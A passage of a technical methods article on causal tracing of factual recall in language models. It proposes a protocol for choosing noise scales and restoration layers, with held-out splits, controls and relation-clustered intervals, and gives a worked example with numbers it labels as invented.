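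The average did show the division, but it also showed a weak MLP effect at the late site. Niu and colleagues conclude that such exceptions aren't negligible and that the pattern is less stable than Meng and colleagues thought. A weak average effect is easy to misread. If a fifth of the facts had a late MLP effect of 10 points and the others had none, the average would be 2 points, even though no fact in the sample had an effect of that size.

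Niu and colleagues didn't vary the noise, so the odd traces could come from the facts, the noise draws or both. Rerunning an odd trace with fresh draws would help show which. If the shape stays the same, it probably comes from the fact.

They also traced grammatical agreement. The division disappeared for determiners and nouns ("this mouse", "these mice"). For subjects and verbs, MLPs had their strongest effect in layers 30 to 35 and attention around layer 25, the reverse of their order for facts. A layer chosen on one kind of prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

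The effect of restoration also differs by relation. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, restoring expert 69 raised the logit difference by 1.39 for facts about where people worked, 0.43 for native languages and 0.02 for genres. These groups have only 5 to 12 facts each, but the differences are large enough that the overall mean of about 0.46 depends on how many facts come from each relation. The researchers therefore also computed intervals by averaging within each relation and then resampling whole relations. This is the better default because facts that share a relation aren't independent evidence about factual recall.

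The height of the peak can also vary with the model's confidence. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* split its facts into thirds by clean probability. The peak stayed at the last subject token in the early-to-middle layers in all four models, but its height varied, from 17.7% of the gap in LLaDA's least confident third to 31.0% in its most confident. In LLaMA, a group of 32 facts from a narrower confidence range peaked at 45%, while the groups on either side peaked at 71%. The paper attributes that dip to the small sample, which is plausible and would mean that a peak's height can change this much by chance.

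### A protocol

Some of these steps follow published work and others are new proposals, marked as such.

1. **Choose the facts from the clean run.** Keep facts that the model answers correctly, as Meng and colleagues did, and use the same set at every noise scale. Split them at random into a selection half and a test half, like the discovery and validation sets in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. Balancing the relations across the halves is a proposal.

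2. **Measure σ and write the number down.** State which embeddings it comes from and whether it is one value or one per coordinate. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026), which studies a model that handles both speech and text, describes the original noise as proportional to the standard deviation over all input embeddings. That is accurate, but nobody could repeat the experiment from it without the multiplier.

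3. **Sweep k in the corrupted run.** Values such as 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 would cover the likely range. Venhoff and colleagues ran a similar sweep. Using the same random vectors at every k, scaled up or down, is a proposal that makes the comparison between scales less noisy. An experiment that corrupts several groups of tokens needs a sweep for each. *PRISM Edit* (2026), for example, adds noise to a chosen group in order to separate the contributions of the subject and of the time mentioned in the prompt, and one k may damage the two by different amounts.

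4. **Plot the total effect and choose a working range.** Keep the scales at which the total effect is at least two thirds of its largest value and the model's top answer is still of the right kind, such as a city, on at least 90% of prompts. Both cut-offs are proposals, and somewhat arbitrary. The lower end excludes noise that leaves little to restore, and the upper end excludes noise that destroys the relation too.

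5. **Find the best layer again at each k, on the selection half.** Decide beforehand which layers to search and whether to restore full states, single MLPs or windows. Repeating the search at each k is a proposal, since the published check on Qwen3 kept the layer fixed.

6. **Compare the candidate layers on the test half.** The highest of many noisy values is usually too high. If ten layers all restored 30% of the gap, with independent errors of 2 points, the best-looking one would average about 33%. New facts remove this bias. Repeating the split is also worthwhile. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* did this with five splits and five settings of another threshold, and selected expert 69 in all 25 cases, though always within layer 44.

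7. **Run controls.** Restore a region that should have no effect, as *Trust, but Don't Verify* did. Then insert a clean contribution from a different fact. When *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* did this with expert 69, the logit difference changed by −0.03, compared with +0.46 for the matching fact. That is good evidence against a general repair of the noisy run at the last token, but the same test at the subject tokens would bear more directly on the disputed MLP peak.

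8. **Repeat with token replacement** on every fact that has a suitable partner, since Zhang and Nanda recommend it over noise. Trace the same facts with noise too, so that a difference between the methods can't come from a difference in the facts.

The restored runs take most of the compute. Testing four noise scales with three draws and 200 facts requires 115,200 restored runs at one token position in a 48-layer model. The sweep in step 3 needs only 9,600 corrupted runs for eight scales, three draws and 400 facts, so there is little reason to skip it.

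### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A 48-layer model answers 400 facts correctly, from 20 relations with 20 facts each. Each half has ten facts per relation. The experimenter restores the full state at the last subject token and measures logit difference. The selection half gives these results:

| k | Total effect | Share of the largest total effect | Top answer still of the right kind | Best layer |
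|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 12% | 98% | 23 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 75% | 96% | 17 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 92% | 95% | 16 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 100% | 93% | 20 |

The best layer differs at every k, but k = 1 falls outside the working range. With a total effect of only 0.6, the differences between middle layers are probably smaller than the sampling error, so the result at layer 23 is not evidence of where recall happens.

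For the other scales, the experimenter compares each candidate with layer 16 on the test half. The percentages are shares of the mean total effect at that k.

| k | Candidate | Restored at candidate | Restored at layer 16 | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Layer 17 | 33% | 34% | −1 | −4 to +2 |
| 3 | Layer 20 | 24% | 31% | −7 | −12.5 to −1.5 |
| 5 | Layer 20 | 29% | 22% | +7 | +1.5 to +12.5 |

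The intervals come from the differences within each fact. If the difference between layers 20 and 16 has a standard deviation of 29 points across facts, 200 independent facts give a standard error of 29/√200 = 2.05 points and an interval of ±4.0 points. But facts from the same relation tend to have similar differences. With ten facts per relation and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 + 9 × 0.1) = 1.38, which widens the interval to ±5.5 points.

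The move from layer 17 at k = 2 to layer 16 at k = 3 is not evidence of a shift, because layer 17 did no better than layer 16 on new facts even at k = 2. The distinction between the two layers also hardly matters for editing the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that the best layers to edit overlapped with the traced site but did not match it exactly, and chose them by testing edits directly.

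The peak's move to layer 20 at k = 5 looks real, because layer 20 is worse than layer 16 at k = 3 and better at k = 5, and neither difference has an interval that includes zero. If the difference at k = 5 had been +1, with an interval of −4.5 to +6.5, the curve would have changed shape, but the experimenter couldn't say that the peak had moved. Allowing for the three comparisons in the table would widen the interval at k = 5 to about ±6.8. The interval would still exclude zero, but only narrowly, so the result is worth checking on a second set of facts.

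Token replacement helps to interpret the shift. Suppose that 240 of the 400 facts have partners and the best layer under replacement is 17, which beats layer 20 by 8 points on the test half, with an interval of 1 to 15. Replacement then agrees with the noise at k = 2 and k = 3 but not at k = 5. The strong noise may have disrupted the lower layers, although these numbers alone can't establish the cause.

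A short statement could report all of this:

> We traced 400 facts that the model answered correctly (20 relations, split into halves). We added spherical Gaussian noise to all subject tokens, with three draws per fact. The noise had standard deviation kσ, where σ = 0.050 is the standard deviation pooled over the embedding matrix and k = 1, 2, 3 or 5. Total effects in logit difference were 0.6, 3.9, 4.8 and 5.2. We excluded k = 1 because it barely damaged recall. Full-state restoration peaked at layers 16–17 for k = 2 and 3 and at layer 20 for k = 5. On held-out facts, layer 20 restored 7 points less than layer 16 at k = 3 (95% interval 1.5 to 12.5, clustered by relation) and 7 points more at k = 5 (1.5 to 12.5). When we replaced tokens instead of adding noise, restoration on 240 facts peaked at layer 17. We provide the curve for each relation and the random seeds.
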